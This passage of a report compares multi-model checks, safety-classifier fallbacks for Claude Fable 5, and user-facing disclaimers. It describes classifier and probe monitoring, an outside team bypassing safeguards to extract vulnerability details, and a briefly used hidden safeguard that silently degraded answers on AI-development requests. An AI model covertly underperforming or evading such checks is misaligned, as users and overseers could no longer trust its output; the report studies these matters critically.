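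For Haiku and Sonnet, matching wrong answers were more common than chance would explain, but for Opus there was too little evidence to tell. All four models missed the same six questions. On one of these, they all chose D but the answer key lists B, so the key may be wrong.

### Escalating when a model seems unsure

Low agreement can also trigger a fallback model. Ding simulated a cascade that sends a question from a cheap model to GPT-4.1 when the cheap model's answers vary too much, and compared it with simpler policies.

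| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always use GPT-4.1 nano, the cheapest | 30% |
| Always use GPT-4.1 mini, the mid-tier model | 40% |
| Always use GPT-4.1, the most expensive | 33% |
| Escalate at random | 30–34% |
| Escalate when agreement is low | 30–36% |
| Choose perfectly for every question | 44% |

Ding labels these as GPQA results, but they are close to the averages over GPQA and AIME combined, which would explain why they are lower than the GPQA accuracies above.

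The best version of the cascade scored 36%, 4 percentage points less than using mini for everything. Its trigger worked slightly better than random escalation, which scored 34%. The larger problem was that the cascade sent its hardest questions to a fallback model, GPT-4.1, that was less accurate overall than mini. Chen's cascade, by contrast, escalated from GPT-5-nano to the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

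Agreement was more useful for saving computing power. When Ding stopped asking once the answers had converged, the model needed about 20 attempts per question instead of 50, with the same error rate. An operator can therefore use agreement to decide when to stop, even if the agreed answer may be wrong.

### Evidence that a second model catches confident errors

A second model can sometimes notice a mistake that the first makes with full confidence. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have it read the first model's answer and measure how surprising the text is. It doesn't write an answer of its own, which makes the check cheap. For an answer of T tokens (words or parts of words), the score is:

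surprise = exp(−(1/T)·Σ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the second model gives to token i after reading the question and the answer up to that point. If it gives every token a probability of one half, the score is 2. If it gives every token a probability of 2%, the score is 50, and the operator has reason to recheck the answer.

On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this score, which measures the second model's surprise, ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random ranking. The first model's own uncertainty did so 59% of the time. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the first model's uncertainty sometimes worked better than the second model's surprise. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for leading models whose errors are more alike.

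Two other studies support comparing answers across models. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that disagreement between models exposes wrong answers that one model keeps repeating. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) describes the same effect for programs, where a single model often repeats the same faulty program and a group of different models is less likely to.

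*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) describes Finch-Zk, a system from Amazon Web Services that applies the idea to longer texts. The system rewords the user's question in several ways and collects ten answers from different models. Another model compares each sentence of the original answer with each of the ten and marks it as supported, contradicted or neither. The system then rewrites the doubtful sentences.

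The paper's headline result is a 6–39% relative improvement in F1 for detecting false statements. F1 combines the share of false statements a method finds with the share of its flags that are correct. The 39% gain is over GPT-4 judging each sentence alone, which scored 35.4 compared with 49.2 for Finch-Zk. Finch-Zk caught 53% of the false sentences, and 46% of the sentences it flagged were false. When all ten answers came from Claude 4 Sonnet, the score was 48.5, so using different models added less than one point. For whole answers, it added about three points.

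The corrections depended more on using different models. On GPQA Diamond, they raised Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.8%, or eight more correct answers out of 198, but this gain disappeared when all the extra answers came from Claude. Detection and correction together cost about 40 times as much as a plain answer. With three extra answers instead of ten, the system was cheaper but scored 69.7%, slightly worse than Claude alone. Goel, Schwartz and Qi also warn that models may repeat the same false content, and comparing their answers then reinforces the error.

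### Accepting only unanimous answers

Some of the best results come from accepting an answer only when every model gives it. In an early test, *Probabilistic Consensus through Ensemble Validation* (Naik, 2024) used 78 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written in the style of India's civil service exam. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B answered each one separately. They agreed on 45 questions, which left the other 33 without an accepted answer. Experts confirmed 43 of the 45 agreed answers.

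Naik says that 19 of the 33 questions the rule rejected were sound, but the paper's total of 57 sound questions and its F1 score both imply 14. The paper probably swaps the counts of sound and faulty questions. Either way, the rule rejected at least 14 sound questions and at most 19 faulty ones.

More recently, *Theoria* (2026) tested agreement on much harder problems, using expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Three automated checkers, one based on Claude Opus and another on OpenAI's Codex, examined answers to these questions. Each checker alone approved 57% of the answers, and 91–93% of those were correct. All three approved only 36% of the answers, but 97% of those were correct. That last figure is based on only 67 answers, two of them wrong, and a single checker with a stricter threshold might have done as well.

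Courvoisier, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond human gold standards*, had eight small open models read 1,020 abstracts of medical trials and decide whether each trial tested a drug. In a typical group of three models, all three agreed on 76.1% of the abstracts and were right on 98.2% of those. The true accuracy may be a little lower, because a reviewer rechecked the original human decisions only when at least four of the eight models contradicted them, and so missed errors that the models shared with the humans. The reviewer, who could see the models' explanations, rechecked 88 decisions and sided with the models on 38. In the other 50 cases, at least four models had agreed on a wrong answer.

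*Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle, 2026) tested unanimity on six datasets in which models decide whether a study is relevant to a literature review. The share of unanimous decisions that were right ranged from 81% to 99% across the datasets. The models were old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the dataset with the 81% result.

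| Test | Answers accepted as unanimous | Right under a majority rule | Right when unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models | 32% | 72% | 91% |
| Naik, three models | 58% | 87% | 96% |
| *Theoria*, three checkers | 36% | 94% | 97% |
| Courvoisier and colleagues, three models | 76% | 93% | 98% |
| Hilkenmeier and colleagues, weakest dataset | 57% | 72% | 81% |
| Hilkenmeier and colleagues, strongest dataset | 85% | 95% | 99% |

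Requiring unanimity improved accuracy in every row, so agreement is some evidence that an answer is right. But the error rate among accepted answers ranged from about 1% to 19%, and using more models didn't reliably lower it. Kohli's nine models had a higher error rate than the three models in most of the other tests. An operator can't infer the error rate from the unanimity rule and has to measure it on its own questions.

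### Disagreement as a reason for human review

Disagreement between models is often stronger evidence than agreement. If a question has one right answer and two models answer differently, at least one of them must be wrong, however similar their training. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes a test of software translation in which a faulty translation passed the checks. The researchers discovered the fault only when they tried a second model to save money and got a different result.

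Disagreement between models misses many errors. In experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, it exposed about 40% of the better probe's errors, and the weaker probe made the same mistake in the rest. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) therefore uses disagreement between two models only to decide which cases people should examine. Agreement isn't enough to close a case there, because both models may have missed the same thing.

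Models also disagree when the text is ambiguous and neither has made a clear mistake. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models disagreed with one another much more on texts that also divided human readers. On the more reliable datasets, the models matched a human reader about 89% of the time on clear texts and 66% on ambiguous ones. A second human reader may not settle such cases either, so a hospital whose models disagree about a nurse's note might do better to ask the nurse what she meant.

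On matters of judgment, models can agree with one another more than people do. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) compares labels for 90 items in an astronomy study. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same label to 67 of them, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human raters, one of them a professional, scored 0.17 with each other, and each model scored 0.21 with the professional. A panel of these two models would have flagged only 23 items for disagreement, although the human raters agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.

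Human review of disagreements can take a lot of work. In *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), three models judged 20,000 items on whether companies had followed international accounting rules. They disagreed on 8,839, or 44%, and those went first to human annotators. At the 24% disagreement rate from the medical abstracts, a hospital with 1,000 dosing questions a day would send about 240 to its pharmacists. At three minutes each, that is 12 hours of work a day. Much of that work would confirm the majority answer, since the majority was right on 63% of Kohli's disputed items.

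Reviewing only the disagreements also means that nobody learns how often the models are wrong together. The accounting project excluded its 11,161 unanimous items from human review and set them aside as training data. If 2% of them were wrong, a later model would learn from more than 200 false labels.

An operator can avoid this by having people check some unanimous answers as well. Hilkenmeier and colleagues propose that reviewers first screen 10–20% of the abstracts themselves, compare the results with the models' unanimous decisions, and return to manual screening if the models do badly. If pharmacists check a random sample of 300 unanimous answers and find no mistakes, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such answers are wrong.

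Random checks measure the error rate well but are a slow way to find errors. Gorbett and colleagues found errors faster by reviewing the 10% of claims the models agreed on for which the probes' predictions were least certain. About 23% of those claims were false, compared with 10% in a random selection. This method requires access to the models' internal activations, which operators have for open-weight models but usually not for commercial ones.

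## Fallback models in deployed systems

In Ding and Chen's experiments, a question moved to another model when the first model's answers varied too much. Anthropic's Claude Fable models, which have one of the best-documented fallback systems in public use, switch when a dangerous subject comes up. Their fallback therefore doesn't catch wrong answers about ordinary subjects. It is one of the safeguards that separate Fable from Claude Mythos, the restricted version of the same model.

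### How a flagged request reaches a weaker model

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes the current system, which covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Classifiers check every request and everything the model reads with it, including files, web search results, stored memories and content from connected services. An attached document can therefore trigger the classifiers even when the user's message is harmless.

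When a classifier flags a request, the software runs it again in the same conversation on a model from the Opus class, which is less capable. The user sees a notice that the model has changed, and a label on the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

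The fallback model depends on the subject. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a similar system for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

| Subject of the flagged request | From Fable | From Opus 5.5 | From Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as writing malware | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology with both harmless and dangerous uses, such as virology | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | no fallback |
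| Development of the most advanced language models | Opus 5 | Opus 5 | no fallback |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | blocked | blocked | blocked |

The differences reflect Anthropic's view of what each model can do. It considers Opus 5 less capable than Fable at the long research tasks that make biology dangerous, so Opus 5 can take over biology requests. Opus 5 has its own restrictions on cybersecurity, so those requests go to the older Opus 4.8. The fallback model also has safeguards, so a user may still not get an answer.

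Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the tests and safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, explains the cybersecurity check in more detail. The system screens all traffic with a probe like the one Gorbett and colleagues used, and sends anything suspicious to a separate language model. The results from the probe and the model together determine whether the conversation is blocked.

In a test that required the model to write working attacks on a web browser's code, this check flagged 407 of 410 attempts. It did so after 27 turns on average, so Fable could work on a task for some time before the switch.

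### What developers receive through the API

When developers send requests from their own software through an API (application programming interface), automatic switching to a fallback model is off by default. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that a flagged request returns a normal response marked as a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio". A program that checks only for error codes would record the refusal as a success.

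A developer who wants a fallback can let Anthropic choose the model for each category or name up to three models to try in order. The response identifies the model that answered and marks where any handover occurred. If the check fires while an answer is appearing on the user's screen, the fallback model continues from the text already written, so one answer can come from two models. If the software is waiting for the complete answer, the fallback model starts over.

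For about an hour after a switch, the API may send later requests in that conversation directly to the fallback model. Because no model declined these requests, the responses carry no handover mark, and the developer has to check the usage record to see that the fallback answered. In their launch-day guide, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warned that statistics based on the requested model would be wrong whenever a fallback answered. They also noted that every request needs the fallback setting, including those sent by a "retry" button. If a developer leaves the setting out of those requests, users who press the button get refusals.

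False positives can cost developers money too. At launch, Anthropic did not charge for requests it refused before producing output. It now charges for such refusals in biology, language-model development and reasoning extraction, to make large-scale attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It says its false-positive rates are lowest in these categories, which implies that harmless cybersecurity requests trigger the check more often.

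### The safeguard that users could not see

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Opus 4.8 handled requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing model). From the first day, users received a notice each time this happened.

The hidden safeguard applied only to the development of the most advanced language models, such as the design of systems for training them. For these requests, the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026) in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, states that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." Fable 5 would answer the request itself, but less well. Anthropic listed three ways to weaken the answers: changing the instructions the model receives, adjusting its internal activations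 as it runs, and adding a small set of specially trained parameters.

Some news reports confused the two mechanisms. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, for instance, describes Fable 5 as quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model. That combines the secrecy of one safeguard with the model switch of the others. Anthropic removed the original passage from the system card on 11 June, but the revised card still mentions that the first version altered the model's capabilities while it ran.

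Anthropic had disclosed the policy in one paragraph of a 319-page document, but it did not tell the people who received weakened answers. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics objected to the principle, because they expect a tool either to do what they ask or to refuse openly. An engineer who received a poor design from Fable 5 could not know whether the idea was bad, the model could not do better, or the safeguard had weakened the answer.

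The reversal took about two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes a company statement explaining the original choice. According to the statement, people can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be robust, and that takes time to build. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target and produce few false positives. Anthropic called the original choice "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and began sending these requests visibly to Opus 4.8. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives because of the company's work on the classifiers.

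### The withdrawal and the stricter cybersecurity check

Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after its launch, for reasons the company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and show how an attacker could exploit one of them. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality as people logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone.

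Anthropic then found that Opus 4.8 and several other less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work, not Fable's more dangerous abilities. The finding also shows that sending a request to a weaker model reduces the danger only if that model can't do the task or refuses it.

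The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter classifier. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The 99% figure applies only to a technique the designers trained the classifier to stop, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle an unfamiliar one.

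### False positives and the safety margin

Anthropic deliberately makes its classifiers flag some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The margin makes the company more confident that the classifiers catch dangerous requests, including disguised ones.

Because dangerous requests are rare, such a margin can affect many ordinary users. Suppose that 1,000 of every million requests are dangerous. A narrow check that catches 90% of them and flags 0.2% of harmless requests would miss 100 dangerous requests and flag about 2,000 harmless ones. A wider check that catches 99% and flags 2% would miss only 10, but would flag about 20,000 harmless requests. That is 200 more false positives for each additional dangerous request caught. (These numbers are invented.)

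The tradeoff may still be worthwhile if one missed request could help someone make a biological weapon. A fallback model also makes each false positive less harmful, because the user gets an answer from Opus instead of a refusal. An operator with a good fallback can therefore accept a wider margin than one that can only refuse.

Fable 5's safeguards were broadest in biology at launch. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology queries because narrowing the check first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It later rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. The update, announced on 7 August, cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Students, clinicians, and people with everyday health questions get most of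 the benefit. Queries about virology, toxicology, and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable is not yet suitable for professional biology research.

LatchBio, an outside tester, tried Fable 5.1 on biological data analysis and found that the model still refused many queries, including harmless ones, and sometimes stopped well into a task. In 40% of the mid-analysis refusals, the model had opened a file in a format that biologists use for data on individual cells. This is consistent with a check that covers everything the model reads, although the file's contents may not have caused every refusal. LatchBio recommends setting up a fallback model so that completed work isn't lost.

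### Tests that measured two models under one name

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, describes how Fable's fallback made it hard for independent evaluators to say what they had measured. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched to Opus automatically and recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. Through the API, they could either enable the fallback and get a combined score for two models, or leave it off and count every refusal as a failure.

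Vals AI, a company that runs independent benchmarks, reports in *Claude Fable 5* that the model refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions that the testers used Opus 4.8 as a fallback. The company used Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks in the September test reported in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). It published two sets of scores, one that included the fallback's successes and one that counted every task that needed the fallback as a failure.

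| Test | Fallback answers included | Fallback answers counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, Fable 5 | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1), Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |

Opus supplied correct answers to about 38% of all the science questions. Without those answers, Fable 5 fell from second place to 94th. Neither ranking measures how well the underlying model knows science, because the higher one includes Opus's answers and the lower one treats refusals as if the model didn't know the answer. The higher ranking is still useful to someone who plans to use Fable with the fallback on, if their questions are similar to those on the test.

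In the command-line tasks, 23 of 267 attempts involved the fallback model. The two scores differ by 16 attempts, so about 70% of the attempts with a fallback succeeded, compared with about 86% of the others. The flagged tasks may have been harder, so this gap doesn't measure the harm done by switching.

In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, Fable 5 succeeded on 22.8% of the tasks it handled without its fallback. On those same tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 15.8%. On tasks where Fable's safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8, the score was 17.6%. Over all the tasks, Fable with its fallback scored 22.0%, behind GPT-5.5 at 24.0%. The testers reported that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks, but combining 22.8% and 17.6% in that proportion gives 21.0% rather than 22.0%, so they may have counted refusals differently when calculating the scores.

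The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes evaluation software that records both the model requested and the model that answered. Its *Fallbacks* warns that without a fallback, a refused task typically scores zero, the same as a task the model tried and failed. The software therefore has an option to report each refusal as an error.

### Why this fallback does not correct wrong answers

Fable's trigger detects dangerous subjects, so it flags both right and wrong answers. By the earlier formula for remaining error, a trigger like this reduces errors only if the fallback model is more accurate than the primary model on the flagged subjects, but Anthropic chose its fallback models because they are less capable on those subjects.

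At launch, the safeguards covered most requests related to biology and chemistry, so the nurse's question about a drug dose might have gone to Opus 4.8. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers for clinicians, Opus 4.8 scored 56.9 and Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable, scored 66.0, according to the system card. If that difference carries over to dosing questions, the safeguard made a wrong dose more likely. The safeguard also could not have caught a wrong dose, because the software never compares Opus's answer with one from Fable. After the August update, Fable would probably answer the nurse's question.

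Anthropic's results on the command-line tasks also show a loss of quality. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with Opus taking over in 20.9% of attempts. If Opus had trailed Mythos by its usual 5.3 points in those attempts, Fable would have scored about 1.1 points below Mythos, but it scored 3.7 points below. Opus may be further behind on the kinds of task that set off the classifiers, or it may do worse when it takes over partway through a task. Chance could also explain part of the difference, because the test has only 89 tasks.

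Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks that rarely involve dangerous subjects. The loss of accuracy therefore mostly affects people who work near the restricted subjects.

### What an operator's own figures can show

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a fallback. Only the company can measure this rate, because only it sees the traffic from all its users. The rate depends on what people use the model for and on the unit counted, which here is a session.

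In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) found fallbacks in about 8% of the tasks in its main set of benchmarks, mostly on science questions. On a separate test of office work, Artificial Analysis (2026) found them in 2% of tasks. The Decoder reports 9% for Humanity's Last Exam. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that fallback models produced about 4% of Fable 5.1's output tokens.

| Measurement | What it counts | Share with a fallback |
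|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real use, June | sessions | under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis, office work, June | tasks | 2% |
| Artificial Analysis, main benchmarks, June | tasks | about 8% |
| Anthropic, command-line tasks, June | attempts | 20.9% |
| Artificial Analysis, main benchmarks, September | output tokens | about 4% |

One figure is a share of tasks and the other a share of text, so the drop from 8% to 4% doesn't prove that fallbacks became half as common. The 8% is also consistent with Anthropic's 5%, because a session may contain many requests and most people don't spend their sessions on graduate-level science. However, an average over all users is almost useless to a biology laboratory. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

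A fallback rate also doesn't measure the false-positive rate, which someone can only find by reading a sample of requests and judging which were harmless. The 85% fall in biology fallbacks has the same limitation. If 100 fallbacks became 15, the 85 that disappeared might all have been false positives, or a few might have been dangerous requests that now reach Fable. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the 85% fall is not evidence of that.

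Missed requests are the hardest to count, because a dangerous request that passes every check looks like ordinary traffic. Operators can estimate the rate only by using requests they already know are dangerous, as in the test where Fable's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. They can also invite people to attack the system. Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general technique for defeating the safeguards and did not find one, although AISI made progress towards one in a short period of testing. This shows that a general technique is hard to find, but it does not measure how often narrower techniques succeed.

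### OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations

Anthropic switches dangerous requests to a less capable model, but OpenAI has used switching to give vulnerable users a model that it expected to respond better. In September 2025, it announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI expected them to follow safety guidelines more consistently. This kind of fallback can improve answers, provided the second model is better in such conversations and the trigger detects them.

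OpenAI also disclosed less than Anthropic at the moment of the switch. Later that month, users complained that ChatGPT was replacing GPT-4o, whose manner many of them liked, with another model in the middle of conversations. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system chose a model separately for each message and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Users therefore had to suspect a switch and ask about it, whereas Anthropic's notice appears every time.

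In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. Those figures compare two models on conversations OpenAI selected. They don't show how many distressed users the router recognised or missed, or whether the people it switched to another model were better off.

### Failover when a service is down

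Failover, the use of a backup during an outage, needs its own setup. Anthropic's API fallback runs only when a safety classifier declines a request. If Fable is overloaded or has a server error, the developer gets the error and has to send the request elsewhere. The fallback also needs its second model to be available, so the user gets a refusal if Opus has reached its usage limit.

The June withdrawal showed why the choice of backup matters. A company that used Mythos 5 as its backup for Fable 5 lost both models on the same day because the government's order covered them. The order did not apply to Opus 4.8.

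Backups from different companies can fail together too. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. Cloudflare traced the fault to a bot-detection file that had exceeded a size limit. The models still worked, but many users could not reach them. An outage at one service can also overload others. When ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity all had outages on 4 June 2024, TechCrunch speculated that people leaving ChatGPT might have overloaded the other two.

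If two services are each down 0.5% of the time, each is unavailable for about 44 hours a year. If their outages were independent, both would be down at the same time for only about 13 minutes a year. A single shared outage of three hours would last almost 14 times as long. Before relying on a second provider, a hospital would therefore need to check whether both depend on the same network or cloud company. It could also keep a smaller open-weight model on its own computers, which would still work if the hospital's internet connection failed, though its answers might be less accurate.

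## Experiments on whether disclaimers change what users do

Unlike a fallback model, a disclaimer can prevent harm only by changing what the user does. In most experiments, general notices such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" have had little effect, though more specific notices have sometimes had more.

### Doubting, checking and acting

A disclaimer can prevent a nurse from giving a wrong dose only if she doubts the 10 mg on her screen, looks up the dose, finds the right one, and changes what she gives the patient. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of 18 studies, treats doubt, attempted checking, successful checking and reliance as separate outcomes, because one can occur without the next. The nurse may doubt the dose but have no time to look it up, or she may look it up and not find the right one because the table covers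 only patients with healthy kidneys.

Users who doubt false information when they see it may still accept it. In one of the reviewed studies, Liu and colleagues planted false information in a language model's answers and logged how 77 people used them. Some of the people who relied most on the model hesitated over the false information and then accepted it.

All 18 studies recorded whether people relied on the AI, but only six recorded whether they checked its output and only two whether they doubted it. So when a warning has no effect, the results rarely show which step failed. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they compare, but only three of the 18 studies tested such a warning.

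### What people already know and say they do

A general notice would be most useful to people who think AI is never wrong, but few people think this. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025. Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% said they check results at least some of the time.

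People probably check sources less often than they say. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), participants answered medical questions with the help of an AI search engine that linked to its sources. They reported using the linked sources on 64% to 72% of questions, depending on the group, but clicked a link on only 31% to 35%. Some may have counted reading the link titles as using the sources.

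In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, about 11% of the 890 people who answered the question about checking said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. This works for absurd answers, but a 10 mg dose wouldn't look suspicious because it is normal for most patients.

Checking doesn't always succeed either. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) used a browser extension to record which pages 199 people visited while answering six factual questions. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Some people checked every answer and others checked none, depending mostly on their existing attitudes, such as their trust in chatbots, and hardly on the answer itself.

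People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but those who visited ordinary websites were not. The researchers deliberately chose questions on which online sources conflict, so web searches may work better on simpler ones. The study didn't test a disclaimer, but it suggests that a notice that persuades people to search the web won't necessarily lead them to the right answer.

### A trial with medical students

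ChatGPT's standard notice reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested it on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read descriptions of three patients and chose between two diagnoses for each. Students then saw feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other diagnosis, and they could change their answer. One of the two groups saw the notice displayed prominently with the feedback, and the other did not.

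Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59). Given the 15.3% baseline, that interval corresponds to a rate with the notice of about 8% to 32%. The trial could therefore have missed a substantial effect in either direction, and the title's claim that such warnings "fail" is stronger than the data support.

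The trial also could not show whether the notice helps people reject wrong advice. Kıyak and colleagues had made every case ambiguous by including signs of both diagnoses, so a student who switched was not necessarily making a mistake. The students were already wary of ChatGPT, which left little reliance for a warning to reduce. On a scale from 0 (ignoring advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), they averaged 0.15, half the average in an earlier analysis of many advice experiments.

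Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who were warned explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of the others. This was one hint that the notice made students think, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.059, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about 6% of the time if the notice had no effect).

### Logic questions and jars of beans

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) came closer to testing whether a disclaimer helps users tell good advice from bad. Each of its 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in the jars shown in two photographs. Participants answered alone, saw advice written by GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad.

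One group saw plain advice. A second group saw advice that ended with a disclaimer beginning "Remember to verify this information". A third saw highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. The fourth received an argument that implied the answer without stating it.

To measure appropriate reliance, Bo, Wan and Anderson divided the rate at which people followed helpful advice by the rate at which they followed harmful advice. They counted only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. A ratio of 1 means that people followed good and bad advice equally often. These are the results for the logic questions:

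| Group | Followed helpful advice | Followed harmful advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

The disclaimer was the only measure that raised the ratio significantly (p = 0.04). The other two reduced over-reliance more, but people in those groups also followed less of the helpful advice, a drop that could be due to chance. People who saw the disclaimer followed slightly more of the helpful advice. That is better than the earlier arithmetic on warnings, which assumed that acceptance of good and bad advice would fall equally.

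In the jar task, the disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio. Bo, Wan and Anderson calculated it in three ways, depending on how far an estimate had to move towards the advice to count as reliance. The ratio rose from 1.07 to 1.17, from 1.32 to 1.38, and from 1.45 to 1.91, with p-values between 0.2 and 0.4. Under the strictest definition, which required people to adopt the advice almost completely, the disclaimer cut reliance on harmful advice from 32% to 21% (p = 0.02). Reliance on helpful advice also fell, from 47% to 39%, though that drop could be due to chance.

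The success on the logic questions comes from about 170 decisions per group on the same two questions. The researchers made 36 comparisons of this kind without correcting for multiple testing, so a single p-value of 0.04 is weak evidence. The disclaimer also did not significantly raise the share of logic questions that people finally got right.

Participants also could not do what the disclaimer told them, because the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources, so they could only think again. The experiment therefore shows how a disclaimer may affect someone's judgment, but not whether it would lead a nurse to check a reference book.

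### A classroom with an unreliable tutor

The experiment closest to ordinary use took place in a Canadian university database course in March and April 2024. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave students a GPT-4 tutor for an assignment worth bonus marks, which 199 of them completed. In half the conditions, the researchers instructed the tutor to end each response with a reminder of its limits, such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

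On the first question, students answered alone and then revised their answers with the tutor's help. The tutor was bad at this question, and students' scores fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1 after using it, while their confidence rose. The average drop was 0.05 for students who saw disclaimers and 0.14 for those who didn't.

That difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation and falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Students with disclaimers also changed their answers less often, 1.04 times on average against 1.26, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.19). They wrote longer messages to the tutor, 26 words on average instead of 22 (p = 0.03), which may mean they questioned it more carefully.

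Bo, Kumar and colleagues recommend disclaimers as a low-effort way to reduce over-reliance. The results are encouraging, but the instruction to add a disclaimer was part of the tutor's own instructions, so it may have changed the tutor's advice as well as adding a warning. A cleaner test would attach the same disclaimer to identical answers, as the experiment with the logic questions did.

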